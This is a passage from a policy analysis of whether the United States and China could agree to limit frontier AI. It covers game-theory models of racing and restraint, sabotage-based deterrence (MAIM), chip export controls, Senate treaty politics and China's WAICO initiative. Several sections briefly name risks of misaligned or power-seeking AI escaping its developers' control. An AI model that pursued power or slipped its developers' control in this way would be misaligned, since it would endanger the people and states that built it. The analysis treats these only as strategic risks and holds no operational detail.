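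Fearon also explains why some negotiations never become serious. If leaders think no agreement could be enforced, they have no reason to bargain hard over its terms. They may discuss monitoring instead, or sign something vague for political reasons. Many AI declarations since 2024 look like vague texts of this kind, including the sentence on nuclear weapons from Lima. But governments that have not yet decided what they want also produce vague texts, so vagueness alone does not prove that enforcement is the obstacle.

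### Relative gains

The analysis so far has assumed that each state cares only about its own payoff. Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, argued that this is too optimistic, because states have no world government to protect them and worry about becoming weaker than their partners. A state may therefore refuse a deal that would benefit it if the deal would benefit its partner more. A state's **relative gain** is its gain compared with its partner's.

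Grieco expressed the idea as a formula in which a state's satisfaction equals its own payoff minus some multiple of the rival's lead. A simpler version, which ranks the outcomes the same way, subtracts *w* times the rival's payoff from the state's own. If *w* is zero, the state ignores its rival, and if *w* is one, it cares only about the gap.

Now suppose one state is ahead in AI. If both race, the leader gets 2 points a year and the follower gets 0, while mutual restraint still gives each 3. The leader therefore gains 1 point a year from the ban and the follower gains 3.

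- The leader values restraint at 3 − 3*w* and racing at 2. It refuses the ban once *w* exceeds one third.
- The follower values restraint at 3 − 3*w* and racing at −2*w*. It accepts for any *w* up to one.

A ban that benefits both states can fail because the leading state dislikes how much the follower gains. The follower's support is very weak evidence that the ban is a good idea for the leading state, since the follower would want it either way.

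The leader is also more tempted to cheat, even if neither state cares about relative gains, because it loses less than the follower when the deal collapses. With a prize of 4 and *d* at 0.9, the follower would have to detect the leader's cheating within six years, while the leader could take thirteen years to detect cheating by the follower.

In *Neo-institutional realism*, Lieshout (1992) criticised Grieco for neglecting what happens without an agreement. A state facing destruction by an enemy will join an alliance even if its ally gains more, because the alternative is worse. The leader's calculation above does include the alternative to a ban, and it favours rejecting the ban only because the leader would do reasonably well in a race. If the race became more dangerous, the leader might accept the ban even if it cared just as much about its rival's gains.

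The reason a state cares about the gap also matters. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, traced the concern to the constraints that states face, whereas earlier writers had mostly traced it to different assumptions about what states want. Fearon similarly argued that a true relative-gains problem arises when a state fears that its partner will later use its gains for military threats or economic extortion, since the partner cannot credibly promise not to. By his standard, a government that opposes a limit on AI because its companies would lose sales is bargaining for a better deal and could in principle be compensated. Payment would not resolve the objection of a government that expects its rival's models to help disable its missiles.

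Duncan Snidal's central result was that relative gains matter less as the number of states increases, and he defended it in an exchange with Grieco and Powell (Grieco, Powell and Snidal 1993). Grieco replied that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument. Frontier AI is close to the two-state case, where, on Snidal's view, relative gains matter most. His result is more encouraging for bans on surveillance or manipulation, which would involve many states roughly equally.

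### A disaster that both sides would share

The best reason for a leader to accept limits is that an uncontrolled AI could harm the state that built it as well as its rival. Suppose that a race carries some yearly probability of a disaster in which each side loses 20 points, and that the ban removes this risk. With *w* at 0.5, the leader values restraint at 1.5 and racing at 2 minus 10 times that probability, so they accept the ban when they think the probability is above 5%.

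The figure is 10 rather than 20 because the formula treats the rival's losses as partly offsetting the leader's own. That may be realistic for a wave of cyberattacks, but it makes no sense for a disaster that destroys both states. The last column of the table therefore counts the leader's own loss in full and ignores the rival's.

| Weight on the rival's payoff (*w*) | Yearly risk above which the leader accepts | The same, if the rival's ruin is no comfort |
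|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Accepts without any risk | Accepts without any risk |
| 0.5 | 5% | 2.5% |
| 0.7 | 18% | 5.5% |
| 0.9 | 85% | 8.5% |
| 1 | Never accepts | 10% |

Even an intensely competitive government should therefore accept limits if it believes a race is quite likely to destroy it. The percentages refer to the risk that the ban removes, so if a ban halved a 6% risk, the leader should count 3%.

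### The case for racing

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that at least matches the most competent humans in every cognitive field. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the case for racing to build it, then disputes that case. The case rests on four assumptions: AGI is feasible soon, whoever controls it first will be able to dominate everyone else, it matters a great deal who that is, and some other state is racing or will race.

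Advocates of racing respond to safety concerns by arguing that slowing down could delay safety work too, because researchers may need highly capable models to learn how to control them. They also argue that AI could speed up AI research, which might turn a small lead into an enormous one. And if AGI could cure diseases and make people richer, each year of delay would postpone those benefits.

This argument is serious because a state that holds back may lose its independence if all four assumptions hold and the rival will race whatever anyone does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum themselves decline to say that a state should hold back in those circumstances.

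#### Is there a decisive prize?

A small lead in AI may not give a state much advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that dominance could require being far ahead, because a rival with slightly weaker AI might still defend itself. Military strength also depends on making large numbers of drones and other weapons, and robotics has progressed comparatively slowly. A nuclear-armed state that is behind in AI still has its missiles, unless the leading state finds a way to disable them.

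Large leads are also hard to keep. A rival can train its own system on the answers of a leading model, or steal the model itself. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put the security of AI companies in 2025 at level two or three on a five-level scale. Only the top level would stop the best-resourced state attackers.

Their case is weakest if AI quickly takes over AI research, because a leader could then pull far ahead before anyone managed to steal or copy its work. They reply that such a rapid advance would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its own systems, and that it could not dominate the world with AI it did not control. That risk is a reason to fear pursuing dominance, but it does not make dominance impossible. This affects the detection calculation, because even a modest chance of a prize worth hundreds of points would raise the gain from cheating well above the 20 points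 that already required detection within a year.

#### Is the risk shared, and do leaders believe in it?

States share some of the dangers. A misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its makers did not intend, would also harm the country that built it, and a preventive war against an AI programme would hurt both sides. But if the winner of the race uses an obedient AI to dominate the loser, the loser bears almost all of the harm. The shared dangers give states a reason to stop, while the danger of being dominated gives each a reason to race. Warnings that mix the two may therefore push governments in either direction.

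The table's thresholds apply to a leader's own estimate of the risk. A leader with *w* at 0.5 that estimates the yearly risk at 1% will refuse the ban, even if the true figure is 20%. It also has grounds to distrust a rival's warnings, because a follower gains from limits whether or not the danger is real. Evidence that both sides can check, such as a failed safety test that either could repeat, should be more persuasive than statements from either government.

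#### Does the leader know that it leads?

Suppose each state thinks it has an even chance of being the leader. Each then expects a race to bring 1 point to itself and 1 to its rival. Restraint is worth 3 − 3*w* to each state and racing is worth 1 − *w*, so both accept the ban if *w* is below one. If *w* is above one third, the leader refuses once the states learn who leads, and both refuse if each believes it leads.

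Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman found something similar in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), a mathematical model of teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses how much safety to give up for speed. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins, and the less safety the winner has kept, the more likely a disaster is. The model also includes how much a team minds losing to a competitor, called enmity, which ranges from zero, where the team does not care who wins, to one, where it thinks losing is as bad as a disaster.

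When two teams know each other's skill, the leader can choose a safety level up to its lead divided by the enmity between them. Above that level, the follower would find it worthwhile to cut its own safety and overtake. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.6, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, which leaves a 50% risk of disaster. If enmity rises to 1, the risk rises to 70%. If it falls to 0.3, the leader can be completely safe. The race is most dangerous when the teams are close in skill, know it, and hate each other. Teams take more care when they don't know anyone's skill, including their own.

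Ignorance does not always help negotiators. In Fearon's model, states hold out because they are uncertain how badly the other side needs an agreement. Checking compliance with a ban also requires some openness. It would probably help to negotiate before one side has a clear and lasting lead, and to design checks that reveal whether a party has broken the rules without revealing how good its models are.

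### The case against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing is bad even for the likely winner. If racing makes developers move twice as fast, safety researchers have half as long to study the models at each level of capability before more dangerous ones replace them. Safety tests also lose much of their value if a government will not let developers stop when a model fails them. Some of the necessary work is political, such as passing laws or reassuring a rival that might otherwise start a war, and faster computers do not speed it up much.

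They summarise their argument by changing the payoffs in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Only the order of the numbers is supposed to matter:

| Version | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As advocates of racing see it | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| With the risks of a race added | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| With doubts about dominance added | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

They conclude from the last row that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but this is true only of strict dominance. A state now does equally well either way if its rival holds back, but it still gets a payoff of 1 rather than 0 by racing if its rival races. A cautious government looking only at these numbers would therefore still race. If it thought that racing alone was even slightly better than mutual restraint, it would be back in the original dilemma.

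The stronger part of their argument is that a state influences what its rival does. A government that announces a race gives its rival a reason to join, so believing that a race is inevitable can bring one about. In July 2025 they thought that no race to AGI had begun, because government investment was low, researchers were moving between countries and companies were releasing many models openly. That judgement is well over a year old and may no longer hold. If a race has begun, a state can still try to end it, but it is harder to persuade a rival that is already racing to stop than to avoid provoking it in the first place.

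On balance, the case against racing seems convincing for a state that believes the shared dangers are substantial and can check what its rival is doing. Without such checks, a state that held back would be relying on its rival's good sense. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept this and call for both verification and penalties strong enough to deter cheating, though they say there are few concrete proposals for the penalties.

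### Threatening sabotage instead of signing a treaty

States might also restrain one another without any agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed a system of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. No state would try to build an AI that could dominate the others, because it would know that its rivals would disable the project. They could begin with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres.

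MAIM is attractive because it needs neither ratification nor trust. It makes cheating less worthwhile because a state that cheats risks having its project sabotaged. But the sabotage has to be very reliable. If a successful project is worth 20, a sabotaged one is worth 1 and complying with the ban is worth 3, sabotage has to succeed about nine times in ten before cheating stops being worthwhile.

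Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that anyone could sustain such a system for long. Better algorithms and chips will eventually let developers do without huge data centres, and saboteurs cannot easily find or destroy small, scattered ones. Large projects will also improve their defences, partly by using AI to repair their own software. If sabotage and cyberattacks stop working, states will have only missiles left, and a threat to fire them at a nuclear power's data centres is either not credible or very dangerous.

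The system also depends on each government knowing roughly which projects its rivals would attack and believing that they would really do it. Everyone can recognise a nuclear explosion, but AI improves gradually, so a government might cross a rival's threshold for attack without realising it, or bomb a data centre that was doing something harmless. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that states competing in this way would have reasons to build AI that is good at seeking power over an adversary, one of the traits safety researchers most want to avoid.

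They do not reject deterrence completely, because a race could also lead to nuclear war, and they cannot say which danger is greater. A temporary pause enforced by threats might allow time for safety research if a catastrophe seemed close. But a state planning sabotage has to know where its rival's projects are and how advanced they are, which is much the same information that a treaty's inspectors would collect. It has to get that information by spying and act on its own reading of the evidence, with no agreed procedure for the other side to explain itself before an attack.

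## What the United States wants, refuses and might accept

The United States approaches a ban with a president who is sure that it leads in AI. "We are leading China, and all others," Donald Trump wrote on 14 September 2026. He has often said that the country that leads in AI "wins", according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). Also in September 2026, he called the idea that AI threatens human survival a "hoax". In the calculations above, a leading state rejects a ban if it cares a great deal about the gap with its rival and sees almost no shared danger.

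### Three statements in two months

On 22 September 2026, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. Kovac (2026) reports in *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address* that Trump likened people who warn about AI to those who had warned about global warming, and that he refused to "stifle growth". He also said that "we have to be careful".

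In a CBS interview broadcast on 8 November, days after his party lost the midterm elections, Trump said "I don't mind guardrails". He added that he did not want regulation to put the country in "a deep second position" behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026).

On 19 November, Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders at the APEC summit in Shenzhen that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. But he also said "we oppose any form of robust regulation" and "we won't allow that to happen", according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026). In the excerpts that reporters circulated, he named no rule or proposal that he wanted to stop, according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026).

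The November interview seems to show a change of mind, though probably a smaller one than the headlines suggested. Trump was talking about safeguards he might work out with Democrats, which means American law, whereas in New York and Shenzhen he was addressing foreign governments. The three statements are consistent if he will accept rules that Washington writes and can repeal, but not rules that other states would write or enforce. Roytburg reports that on 24 September Trump posted "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning his own Justice Department.

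His administration already controls AI companies more than his speeches imply. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that in October the White House set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The task force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. A Senate bill would require approval before each release, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes as a formal version of what the administration does now. So the administration seems to object mainly to foreigners having a say, and much less to control itself.

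### The interests behind the refusal

The United States' most obvious interest is in keeping its lead in AI. It has by far the most compute, so it would lose more than anyone from a cap on training. It also wants the rest of the world to use American chips and models, which brings in revenue and gives Washington influence over whoever depends on them.

American armed forces also expect AI to help them against opponents with more soldiers or ships, and they do not want to give up a capability before they know what it can do.

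Distrust of the UN goes well beyond AI. Trump repeatedly attacked the organisation at the end of his September speech and called the members of its Human Rights Council "craven hypocrites", according to *‘Craven Hypocrites!’ Trump Rages at UN Officials in Wild UN Speech* (Griffing, 2026). Better treaty drafting will not overcome this kind of objection, though negotiating in a different venue might avoid it. But a year earlier, when he proposed using AI to help enforce the Biological Weapons Convention, Trump said he hoped the UN could play a constructive role.

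Washington doubts China's good faith too. ABC News reports that the United States has accused China of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American models. If officials believe that Chinese companies are already secretly copying American work, they will not have much trust in China to keep a treaty. But some of the distrust rests on poor information. Trump told CBS that China had no restrictions on AI, yet since 2023 Beijing has required chatbots to pass through a security assessment before companies offer them to the public.

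Industry also influences the US position. Jensen Huang, who ran the chipmaker Nvidia until this autumn, had an outsized role in shaping White House policy on AI and China, according to Business Standard. Nvidia earns more when more companies in more countries train large models, so it has reason to oppose both a cap on training and tight export controls. Huang's departure has weakened the main commercial voice for selling to China, but it has not obviously strengthened anyone who wants a treaty.

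### Export controls instead of mutual limits

Washington would rather restrict China than accept limits that bind both countries. Since October 2022, it has progressively tightened controls on advanced chips and the machines that make them to deny Chinese companies the compute they need for frontier models, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

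Under the controls, a company needs a licence to ship listed chips to certain destinations or for certain uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lists chips by their performance and can refuse a licence. The controls also cover chips that foreign factories make with American technology.

Until November 2026 there was a large gap. A Chinese company could rent time on American chips in, say, a Malaysian data centre, and nothing would cross the Chinese border except data. A new rule, in force since 19 November, narrows the gap in two ways:

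- **Data centres anywhere.** A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, scores about 15,800, so the limit comes to roughly 760 of them, a tiny fraction of what a frontier developer uses. Linked sites count as one.
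- **Five countries.** Suppliers now need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for customers that have American headquarters.

Data centres that were already serving such Chinese customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also formally scraps most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and its successor never enforced. The scrapped parts include American export law's only category written for AI models themselves, which controlled the export of some models' trained parameters. The law is still strict about hardware.

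This policy appeals to a government that distrusts its rival because the president needs no Senate vote or foreign consent, and no inspector enters an American laboratory. The policy also makes a ban less appealing. In the earlier example, the leader refused the ban if the weight it placed on the rival's payoff exceeded one third. If export controls raise the leader's income from the race from 2 points a year to 2.5, that threshold falls to one sixth.

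But export controls do nothing to prevent an accident in an American laboratory, and they have not stopped Chinese developers from making major advances. Beijing also presents them as an attempt to secure an American monopoly, which makes any American proposal for limits look like another such attempt.

#### Could Washington trade them?

Looser US chip controls were among Xi Jinping's main requests when he visited Washington in September, according to Roytburg. The United States has traded controls before. In November 2025 it suspended for a year a rule extending its restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, and in return China suspended new controls on rare earths, metals that many electronics makers need.

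The authorship of the new chip rule is also weak evidence that the United States might accept a trade. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule (BIS, 2026). *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes an expert at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also made the proposal to China on incident notification. The Treasury is therefore involved in both the chip rule and the talks, which would make a trade easier to arrange. It is equally possible that the White House did not trust BIS to write a tough rule.

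Rented compute would be safer for the United States to offer than chips. Washington cannot recover chips already in China if China breaks the agreement, but a data centre in Singapore can cut off a customer the same day. An agreement could let Chinese companies rent more computing power as long as they passed agreed safety tests. Nobody in the administration has proposed this in public, and the timing is bad. The Nvidia scandal has emboldened members of Congress who want stricter controls, and in early December members of both parties attacked Huang at hearings in the House and the Senate.

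Some of the Americans who most want an agreement do not want to make concessions for it. In his September essay, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for cooperation with China on the pace of development and also for keeping the chip controls. China's foreign ministry responded by condemning "fearmongering" and confrontation.

### What the United States has accepted before

The best guide to what the United States will sign is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which it wrote itself. The State Department announced the declaration in The Hague in February 2023 and issued a revised version that November.

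The final text lists ten measures that states should take. Military lawyers should review AI capabilities, and senior officials should oversee uses with serious consequences, such as weapons. Personnel should understand a system's limits well enough not to trust it blindly. Armed forces should test each system throughout its working life and be able to switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways.

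None of the Declaration's ten measures forbids anything or creates a legal duty. The February draft came nearest to a prohibition in a sentence on keeping humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the final version left that sentence out. American officials saw the Declaration as an extension of the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, so they were asking other armed forces to behave roughly as the American military had already promised to.

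By 27 November 2024, 58 states had endorsed the US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a respectable number for a text less than two years old. They included Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, but not China, Russia or India. The endorsements show that the United States can organise support for military norms when it wants to, but they are poor evidence that its rivals would join, since hardly any of them endorsed the declaration.

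The present administration has not renounced the Declaration but has done little with it. In August 2026 the text was still on the State Department's website, with a list of endorsers that dated from the last weeks of the Biden presidency. In February 2026, 35 governments at a conference in Spain signed a separate set of principles on military AI. The United States did not sign, although it had endorsed the equivalent document in Seoul in 2024. A new president can evidently let a political declaration lapse without announcing it.

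### The argument inside the country

On 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay asking AI companies to slow down and give independent evaluators complete access to their laboratories. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported it. Huang called the fears overblown. Trump singled out Amodei and wrote that his administration had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies (Roytburg, 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*). The Pentagon had already designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

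Amodei and Altman do not speak for the whole industry, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has not supported them. Roytburg points out that extensive testing and verification are easiest for a few rich companies, such as Anthropic and OpenAI. This is a fair reason to examine their proposals closely, but it does not make the dangers any less real. A company that only wanted to keep out competitors would also have little reason to invite outsiders into its laboratories.

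The government also worries about commercial competition from China's open models, and Bessent said in September that the United States needed more of its own to counter them. If American companies release more open models, a duty to build models that refuse dangerous requests would become awkward for the United States as well as China.

#### The bills before Congress

As of 4 December 2026, Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI, none of which had become law. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block a dangerous model, and leave stronger state laws in place.

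| Bill | Sponsors | Who tests the models | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Independent organisations | Developers need approval before each release |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Government may limit how fast capabilities grow |

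The FRONTIER Act began in July with Republican sponsors, Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, who wanted uniform national standards to replace differing state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Obernolte has not formally joined the revised version, so the SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three bills with a Republican backer. However, Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, supports a "kill switch" for models that go rogue.

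The SAFE AI Act matters most for a treaty. Hashim and colleagues note that it would in effect allow the government to ban fully automated AI research, one form of recursive self-improvement. But most of its measures would start only after 18 months.

A domestic law could make an international one more attractive, because American companies under limits at home would want their foreign competitors under the same limits. Something similar happened with the gases that damage the ozone layer, which the United States banned in most spray cans in 1978. American manufacturers began to support international controls in 1986, and the Senate approved the Montreal Protocol 83 to 0 in 1988. But those manufacturers expected to sell substitutes for the gases, and nobody has a substitute for a frontier model.

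### Sixty-seven votes

A treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate, or 67 votes if all 100 senators vote. Republicans held 53 seats before the midterms and lost at least seven, according to CBS News' *10 takeaways from Trump's 60 Minutes interview* (2026). Democrats and their allies should have about 54 seats from January 2027. Even if they all voted for a treaty, it would still need about 13 Republican votes.

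Winning Senate approval for an AI treaty would be difficult but conceivable. In December 2010, 13 Republicans voted for New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, after President Barack Obama had promised a great deal of money to modernise the American arsenal. But the Senate rejected a comprehensive ban on nuclear tests in 1999 by 51 votes to 48. In 2012 a convention on the rights of disabled people fell five votes short of the required two-thirds majority because opponents saw a threat to American sovereignty, even though its drafters had taken much of it from American law. An AI treaty that included a UN body would draw the same objection.

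The Senate arithmetic matters only if a president wants the treaty, because senators cannot approve a text that the president has not submitted. Trump's term runs until January 2029. Presidents also claim the power to leave treaties without asking the Senate, as Trump did with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019. He has also taken the country out of the Paris climate agreement twice. Foreign negotiators therefore have good reason to wonder whether later presidents will keep an American commitment.

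Easier routes include a political declaration, which a president can make alone, and an international agreement that Congress approves by ordinary legislation, as it did in 1972 for the first limits on American and Soviet missile launchers. A 1961 law requires either a treaty or such legislation for commitments that limit American armaments in a militarily significant way. That requirement probably wouldn't apply to a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons, since the United States has already renounced the weapons, but it might well apply to a limit on military AI.

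### The terms of a possible agreement

Put together, the record suggests that Washington would consider an agreement that was narrow, that it had negotiated with Beijing or a small group of states, and that placed no international body above American companies. The commitments would have to bind China at least as tightly. Armed forces and intelligence agencies would stay outside, except perhaps for nuclear launch. On particular subjects the probable answers differ a good deal:

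| Subject | Probable American answer | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI deciding to launch nuclear weapons | Yes to a short statement, no to a wider UN text | The Lima statement of 2024 and the later vote in the General Assembly |
| AI help with biological weapons | Yes to the ban, reluctant about inspections at home | Trump's offer of 2025 and the rejection of inspectors in 2001 |
| Notifying China of serious AI incidents | Yes | Bessent proposed it |
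| Autonomous weapons | Non-binding principles at most | The 2023 Declaration and its neglect since |
| Recursive self-improvement or large training runs | No, unless China accepts the same limit and Washington can check it | Trump's speeches, against one draft bill |

Bessent's proposal is the strongest evidence that an agreement is possible, since a government that wanted no shared arrangements would not have made it. But the proposal is for a procedure and prohibits nothing. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University told ABC News that a formal agreement "may be near impossible" and that the two presidents need only acknowledge that AI endangers both countries. Trump has not quite acknowledged even that. On the day he received Xi in Washington, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Hours later, Xi said beside him that AI must always remain under human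 control.

Events in November also make an early deal look less likely. Within eleven days after the CBS interview, the administration had tightened the chip controls and Trump had told the leaders in Shenzhen that he would not allow robust regulation. A binding global treaty that includes the United States therefore looks very unlikely before 2029. A short joint statement with China about biological weapons looks possible sooner, because Washington would give up almost nothing and Trump could present it as his own idea.

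## What China wants, refuses and might accept

China's government calls for international governance of AI in almost every official text on the subject and wants the UN to lead it. It seldom names anything that a state would have to stop doing. Its most specific proposed ban, on autonomous weapons, would cover very few such weapons.

### Official statements since 2023

Xi Jinping announced China's basic position in October 2023, at a forum for countries in the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023) sets out this position in 11 proposals. It says that developers should ensure that AI "always remains under human control", that governments should set up testing based on levels of risk, and that all countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI. It also says that governments should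 proceed gradually and by consensus, and that China supports discussions within the UN on an international institution to govern AI.

The Initiative contains no prohibitions. Its strongest verb is "oppose", which China applies mostly to what it accuses other governments of doing, such as forming "exclusive groups" to hold back other countries' AI or using "unilateral coercive measures" to disrupt supply chains. China also opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in another state's internal affairs. It asks only that countries, "especially major countries", be prudent and responsible about military AI.

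In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang presented a Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai. Most of its 13 points are about building and spreading AI through data centres, shared data, open-source software and help for poorer countries. The part on safety covers risk assessment, tiered management and sharing information about threats. It also backed the UN's planned scientific panel and Global Dialogue.

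When Xi said at the White House in September 2026 that AI must always be under human control, he was repeating settled policy. His government had used almost the same words in 2023, so the remark is poor evidence of either new alarm in Beijing or a concession to Trump. Roytburg thought it echoed the speakers at the Security Council a day earlier, but China's position predates their speeches.

In Shenzhen in November, Xi again called for human control of AI, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). His prepared speech to the other APEC leaders gave more attention to growth. In it, he described the digital economy and AI as "engines of innovation-driven growth" and encouraged "the broad application of AI" (Xi, *Remarks by Chinese President Xi Jinping*, 2026).

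On 20 November US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed at their Shenzhen meeting to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would go well beyond the sentence on nuclear weapons that Xi and Joe Biden agreed in Lima. It is hard to tell how far beyond, because Bessent described the agreement differently within one interview. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions", then that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version would rule out a drone that picks its own target, while the second would let machines choose every target in an offensive that a general had approved.

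American accounts of what Beijing has agreed to also need some care. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that after the September summit the White House said both leaders would call the technology "super intelligence". On 28 September China's foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, was still calling the new talks the "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue". If the two governments report even something as minor as the name differently, a negotiator should want the sentence on military decisions in writing, in both languages.

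Guo welcomed the talks, calling dialogue with the United States an "important pathway", and repeated that the UN should have the central role, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). Two weeks earlier, after his ministry had condemned Dario Amodei's essay, the state-run Global Times went further, calling the essay a "Cold War playbook" full of provisions for containing China, ABC News reported. So Beijing seems willing to discuss safety with Washington, but not as part of a plan that also aims to slow China down.

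### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Li proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in 2025, and 29 countries, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Eight more, including Iran and Vietnam, joined soon afterwards, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, a briefing by SESEC, an office that monitors Chinese standards for European standards bodies. Thirteen of the 37 members are African, more than the "few" that Western experts noted in July.

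Xi presented WAICO as an answer to "the call of the Global South". António Guterres, who attended the launch, called the organization a "natural development" of the 2023 Initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

Joining WAICO does not mean choosing China over the United States, and Kazakhstan and Kenya apparently want whatever each side is offering. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, the American supply-chain initiative, in June and signed the WAICO agreement in July. Kenya also signed the agreement, then in September joined the call for mandatory testing that Finland's president published.

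#### What it can do

WAICO's work is mainly practical. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, lists the functions in its founding agreement. WAICO will train people, encourage open-source development, match countries that need AI with countries that can supply it, and "align and coordinate" strategies, rules and technical standards. The agreement limits WAICO to civilian AI, so it cannot deal with autonomous weapons or nuclear command.

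A Council of all the members makes decisions, with a quorum of two thirds. It tries first for consensus, and if that fails, two thirds of the members present and voting can decide. By November there were 38 founding members, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). If all 38 ratify, 26 make a quorum, and 18 votes would carry a decision in a meeting of that size, or fewer if some members abstained. China has no veto under these rules, but it will have plenty of informal influence as the host and by far the strongest AI power among the members.

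The agreement leaves the legal effect of Council decisions open, so it is unclear whether the Council could make binding rules. Magliveras thinks that WAICO might produce legally binding principles and guidelines without a further treaty. That seems optimistic, because an international organisation has only the powers that its members give it, explicitly or by implication, and a power to coordinate rules is much weaker than a power to forbid something. A member that disliked a ban could argue that the Council had no authority to adopt it, and could also leave WAICO on a year's notice.

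A prohibition would therefore be much safer in a separate treaty, which WAICO's members could still negotiate in Shanghai. Such a treaty would bind China but not the United States, unless Washington joined WAICO, which China founded and hosts. The WAICO agreement enters into force after three ratifications. China's legislature approved it on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026), and EconoTimes reports that China was the first to do so.

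### What Beijing stands to gain and lose

**Chips.** Xi asked in September for looser American export controls, but his government may care more about ending the controls than about getting the chips. Bessent said in November that China could buy Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, under licence, but had ordered few because it was building its own supply. He has an interest in playing down the controls' importance, and he also said Chinese chipmakers were probably "many years behind". Even so, if Chinese chips keep improving, the longer Washington waits to relax the controls, the less it will get in return.

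**A UN in which developing countries have a vote.** Each state has one vote in the General Assembly, where developing countries are a large majority. Their governments want access to AI and help in using it, and Chinese companies have cheap models to offer. In the 2023 Initiative, China asked for "equal rights, equal opportunities, and equal rules" for all countries, which appeals to governments that fear a few American companies will control the technology. But the same majority could vote for measures Beijing dislikes, and many of these governments want a stricter treaty on autonomous weapons than China does.

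China is trying to get its open, cheaper models widely adopted, and some American companies already use them. A strict duty to build models that refuse dangerous requests would badly hurt this strategy. Beijing can oppose such a rule as an attack on developing countries' access to AI, and that complaint would be partly true.

**Political control.** The Communist Party decides what people in China may publish, and it does not want foreigners reviewing how it uses AI to watch its citizens. In the Initiative, China asks companies that supply AI abroad to "strictly abide by" the laws of the receiving country. For a foreign company offering a chatbot in China, that means following Chinese censorship rules. Deferring to local law would also make it awkward for a treaty to ban the kinds of surveillance that some governments practise and others outlaw.

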